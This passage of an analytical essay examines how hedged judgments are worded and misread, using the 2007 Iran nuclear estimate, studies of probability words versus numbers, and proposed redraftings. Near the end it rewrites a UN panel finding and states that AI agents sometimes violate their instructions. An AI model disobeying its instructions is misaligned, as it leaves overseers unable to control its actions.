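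Kent also hoped readers would take "we judge" to mean "probably", or about 75 percent on his scale. Read that way, the first clause of the Iran estimate gives about a 75 percent chance that Iran had halted its program. But by 2007 the agencies were using "we judge" for any analytical conclusion, and many readers took the clause as fact.

The agencies attached percentages to their likelihood words in the 2015 directive on analytic standards, half a century after Kent's article. Other organizations have used different percentage ranges.

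| Scale | "Likely" or "probable" | "Very likely" or "highly likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Kent, 1964 | About 63 to 87 percent | About 87 to 99 percent |
| US estimates, 2007 | Better than even, no number | Higher than "likely", no number |
| US directive, 2015 | 55 to 80 percent | 80 to 95 percent |
| UN climate panel (IPCC) | More than 66 percent | More than 90 percent |
| NATO | 60 to 90 percent | More than 90 percent |

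An 85 percent chance is "very likely" to an American analyst but only "likely" to a climate scientist.

### Words, numbers or both

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the largest test of such a scale, a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight of the climate panel's own sentences containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and estimated the probability the authors had in mind. One group saw the sentences as published, with the panel's table of definitions. The other saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

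In every sample, people read the words as closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Most put "very likely" at around 70 percent, according to a summary from Fordham University, where Budescu works. When the sentence included numbers, twice as many people read the most extreme terms correctly. Even then, only 40 percent gave figures that matched the panel's definitions, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the science news site SciDev.Net.

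Part of the trouble lies in the definitions, which were easier to change than readers' understanding of the terms. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built a new scale from the meanings that American participants gave the four terms in daily use. About 40 percent of Australian and British participants' answers fitted the new definitions, compared with 26 percent for the panel's.

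An experiment with NATO's scale found the same weakness in intelligence wording. About 1,200 Canadians and Americans read a fictional analyst's forecast about a group of displaced civilians. When the forecast gave the probability only as a word, the median reader put both "likely" and "unlikely" near 50 percent, despite having just seen a table of NATO's terms. When it gave NATO's numerical range, readers told the two apart equally well with or without the word.

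The Iran estimate used a weaker format than any of these, a separate box that ranked the words without numbers. That may have affected how readers understood the judgment that Iran was "very unlikely" to have enough uranium by late 2009. Readers who take "very unlikely" to mean something closer to even odds will think 2009 more plausible than the agencies did. But some critics went further and called that date likely.

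Numbers may also be retold more accurately than words, which matters because most people learned of the Iran estimate secondhand. In a conference poster, Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) report that when people retell uncertain messages, numbers are more likely than words to convey the message accurately and without bias. The messages came from official documents on politics, public health and other subjects.

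Words also leave more room for persuasion than numbers do. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) ran two experiments, including one in which they asked academic researchers to describe the size of economic effects to government policymakers. Participants with an incentive to persuade used vague language strategically. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that probability words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey the probability, while numbers do the opposite. This gives drafters who want to avoid recommending policy another reason to prefer numbers. But numbers would not have helped the International AI Safety Report avoid this problem, because its readers found recommendations in sentences that contained no probabilities.

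### What officials do with the hedges

In a 2007 estimate on Iraq, the agencies said they avoided numbers because numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this worry on 407 national security officials and 3,017 people recruited online. Some participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to foreign security forces, with the chances in either words or percentages. They then rated their support for acting, and for waiting until they knew more, on seven-point scales.

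Online participants who saw numbers were less ready to act, by about half a point on average, whereas an illusion of rigor should have made them readier. The effect was larger among 199 officials who read only the hostage scenario. Their support for the raid was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers, and their support for waiting was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. Another 208 officials, who read all three scenarios, showed no clear difference in support for acting. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious is therefore mixed, but nothing suggests that numbers make them reckless.

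When Friedman and colleagues asked participants to estimate probabilities themselves, on questions such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the worst estimators. A rule that requires percentages may therefore help readers but worsen some analysts' judgments unless agencies train the analysts.

National security officials are overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) describes a survey of about 2,000 of them, who estimated, for example, the chances that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that civilians and soldiers, men and women, and Americans and foreigners all attached too much certainty to their answers. The officials were making their own judgments, so the survey doesn't show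 how they read other people's hedges. Still, it gives drafters little reason to expect expert readers to supply doubts that the text leaves out.

The agencies' other scale, for confidence, is harder to test because "confidence" covers several things. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, separate three of them: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable analysts disagree, and how much new information could change the judgment. They gave 223 officials scenarios in which analysts stated a probability and then described each of the three in a plain sentence. All three affected the officials' answers. When analysts said more study would not change their view, officials' willingness to wait averaged 4.3 out of 7 if the analysts agreed and 5.0 if they disagreed.

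President Bush made a real decision of this kind in 2007. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, told him that a Syrian reactor was certainly part of a weapons program, but that he could give this judgment only "with low confidence" because nobody could find the program's other parts. According to Hayden's memoir, which Friedman and Zeckhauser quote, Bush answered that he would not strike the reactor. He evidently understood that Hayden could be sure of the judgment and still lack the evidence to justify a war.

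The experiment doesn't show that officials would get as much from the bare label "high confidence", which is all that the first clause of the Iran estimate gave them.

### What the experiments leave out

In all these studies, the event is clear and only its probability is in doubt. In 2007, many readers misunderstood what event the estimate described. Giving the probability as a number, as in "There is a 90 percent chance that Iran halted its nuclear weapons program," would have been just as misleading about the centrifuges at Natanz.

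Fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that distinguishes the "gist" of a message from its exact details, suggests why the footnote failed. *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise* applies the theory and recommends that analysts communicate both the gist and the details. In 2007 the gist of the first clause was that Iran had stopped, and the footnote was a detail. This explanation fits what happened, but it was made after the fact. None of the experiments measured how many readers miss a scope definition, or whether moving it into the sentence helps.

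These studies provide only a little more evidence about people who read a judgment the way that suits them. Budescu told Verma and colleagues that some participants may have let their own views color their estimates, although they were asked only what the authors meant. American readers' interpretations have also varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. But survey participants aren't trying to resist sanctions or embarrass a president, so these effects may be much smaller than those among readers of the Iran estimate.

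None of the experiments used sentences about AI risk either. Researchers could test such sentences cheaply by giving people different versions of a real judgment, asking what it covers and what date it applies to, and having them write a headline for someone else to read. Recruiting people with strong views on both sides would show how much wording can reduce the tendency to read a judgment as supporting one's own view.

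### The remedies and their costs

The officials involved in the Iran estimate have proposed several remedies, mostly based on experience. Treverton thinks the safest course is to assume that the key judgments will become public and to write them accordingly. Of the remedies, this would have caught the problem earliest, because someone would have had to read the first clause as an outsider before the board approved it. But analysts who expect an audience may become timid, which is why McConnell forbade the practice. Writing for the public also doesn't always prevent distortion. The UN's AI panel and *AI 2027* both addressed the public, and readers still changed their claims.

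McConnell later accepted half of this. He told Treverton he had learned to try never to publish key judgments, and to write them "with full context" in case someone publishes them. But more context doesn't help a reader who stops after the first sentence. The Iran key judgments already included two statements that enrichment was continuing. That context needed to be in the first sentence, which has room for one qualification or perhaps two.

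Treverton would have started the scope note with a "flashing light warning" that the estimate was not about Iran's civil nuclear program. Officials would have known at once that the halt did not cover the enrichment they were worried about. But the scope note came two pages before the key judgments, and a reporter looking for the finding would probably have skipped it. The notice about policy recommendations near the front of the International AI Safety Report worked no better. Treverton's more ambitious alternative was to broaden the estimate to the question policymakers were asking, which was how worried they should be about all of Iran's nuclear activities. The warning would then have been unnecessary, but the document would have been larger and the agencies would have had more to disagree about.

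Hadley suggested a pie chart of everything the United States wanted to know about Iran, with larger slices for more important questions. Enrichment would have had a larger slice than weaponization, and the chart could also have shown how much the agencies knew about each. But the agencies would have had to decide which questions mattered most. The Bush administration cared most about enrichment, while a senator who feared a war might have cared most about whether Iran was building a bomb. Choosing between them would have exposed the agencies to the accusation they were trying to avoid, that they were making policy.

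Readers misread charts too. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, asked 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets to judge how likely each of 12 people was to belong to an insurgent group. Lines on a diagram showed the likelihood by a word, a shade of gray or the line's thickness. Participants followed the words better than the thickness and about as well as the shades, but they didn't fully follow the words' official meanings. The study tested judgments of likelihood, not importance, but it gives no reason to expect a picture to be clearer than a sentence.

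Drafters could leave out the headline judgment. The agencies did this in 1990, when they set out on a single page four scenarios for the Soviet Union's next year, giving each a rough probability and about the same amount of discussion. Treverton reports that a search of 379 declassified estimates found no other example. He isn't sure that busy officials would put up with this format, and reporters would probably lead with the most frightening or most probable scenario.

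Drafters could also write a separate summary for readers who don't know the subject. Treverton sees the NIC's "president's summary" of the 1990s as a model. For the Iran estimate, such a summary could have explained in plain words why uranium mattered more than bomb design. But a second text can differ in substance from the first, as the 2002 white paper and the press release for the International AI Safety Report did. A board could limit the differences by approving both texts at the same meeting and publishing them together.

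Warning policymakers earlier might have done more good in 2007 than any rewording of the estimate. Treverton wants a regular channel between the intelligence director or the NIC's chair and the national security adviser, so that the White House knows which estimates are coming and what they are likely to conclude. With a fuller warning in August, Bush might not have spoken of World War III in October, the remark that gave reporters their strongest question. The risk is that an administration that hears early will press for changes, or that people will believe it did.

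Fingar draws a different lesson in *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE*, arguing that the affair strengthens the case for delaying the release of most intelligence assessments. With a delay, people would have argued about the estimate after the decisions it informed. But a delay would not have prevented the leak that Bush and Cheney expected, and other governments would have kept relying on a judgment that Washington had abandoned. Delay is an even bigger problem for AI risk reports. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete roughly triples in half a year, so much better models would already have replaced the ones that a delayed rating described.

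### Rewriting the Iran judgment

Most of these remedies come down to what the first sentence should contain. One version keeps the reversal first but puts the definition and the missing fact about uranium beside it:

> We judge with high confidence that in fall 2003 Iran halted the secret bomb design work we know of, but it is still openly enriching uranium, which will determine how soon it could have a bomb. We have moderate confidence that the design work had not resumed by mid-2007. We do not know whether Iran intends to build a bomb.

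Another version opens with the matter that was more important to the decision, as Hadley's chart would have done:

> Iran is openly enriching uranium and, if it chose to, could probably make enough for a nuclear weapon between 2010 and 2015. We have moderate confidence in those dates. We no longer judge that Iran is determined to build a weapon. We have high confidence that it halted the secret bomb design work that we know of in fall 2003, and moderate confidence that it had not resumed by mid-2007.

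In both versions, the judgment that secret enrichment had only "probably" stopped comes in a later sentence. The table compares the two versions with the original first sentence. Its entries are guesses, because nobody has tested either version on readers.

| Misreading or charge | 2007 wording | Reversal first | Uranium first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran stopped enriching uranium | Easy to make | Hard, if the whole sentence is quoted | Hard |
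| The agencies were sure that all weapons work had stopped | Easy | Harder | Harder |
| The agencies were sure that the halt still held | Easy | Harder | Harder |
| The bomb was further away than before | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Iran was about to get a bomb | Hard | Fairly hard | Easy |
| The agencies buried the news | No basis | No basis | Some basis |

The accusation of burying the news would have been serious. A senator comparing the second version with the 2005 judgment would have found an almost unchanged date at the top and the reversal in the third sentence. Five years after the white paper on Iraq, many people would have assumed the White House had arranged that order.

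A headline writer would cut something important from either version. The first would become something like "Iran halted secret bomb design in 2003", which leaves out the centrifuges. It is still better than the real headlines, because "secret bomb design" is hard to confuse with a plant that inspectors visit. Changing the label therefore helps more than adding the clause about enrichment, and it takes only three words. The second version would become "Iran could have uranium for bomb by 2010", which is alarming and drops both "probably" and "if it chose to".

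On balance, the version that puts the reversal first is better, though Bush would still have faced the questions about World War III, and a government that wanted to avoid sanctions could still have quoted only the first half of the sentence.

### Rewriting a sentence about AI agents

The UN panel's finding that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" has a different weakness. Its scope is clear, but it gives readers no idea of the size of the risk. The panel could have started with its evidence:

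> AI agents sometimes violate their instructions, and no known method reliably prevents this. We cannot estimate how often it will happen or how much harm it will do.

Or it could have followed Treverton and started with a warning:

> Nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. This finding does not cover whether people can stop the agents or how likely a catastrophe is.

The version that starts with the evidence is better on nearly every count. It opens with the news that agents already disobey, so nobody could accuse the panel of burying it. The panel also admits in it that it has no estimate, and without one it can't put a percentage beside the words, which is the remedy with the best experimental support. A reader could still conclude that AI is escaping human control, but would be adding an idea that isn't in the text.

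The warning explicitly rules out that conclusion, but it delays the finding and makes the panel sound defensive. It also adds to the passage the word "catastrophe", which headline writers may pick up.

The headline about "catastrophic harm" took that phrase from Bengio's statement in the press release, so rewording the report would not have prevented it. To control the phrase, the 40 members would have had to agree on the press release as well as the report.
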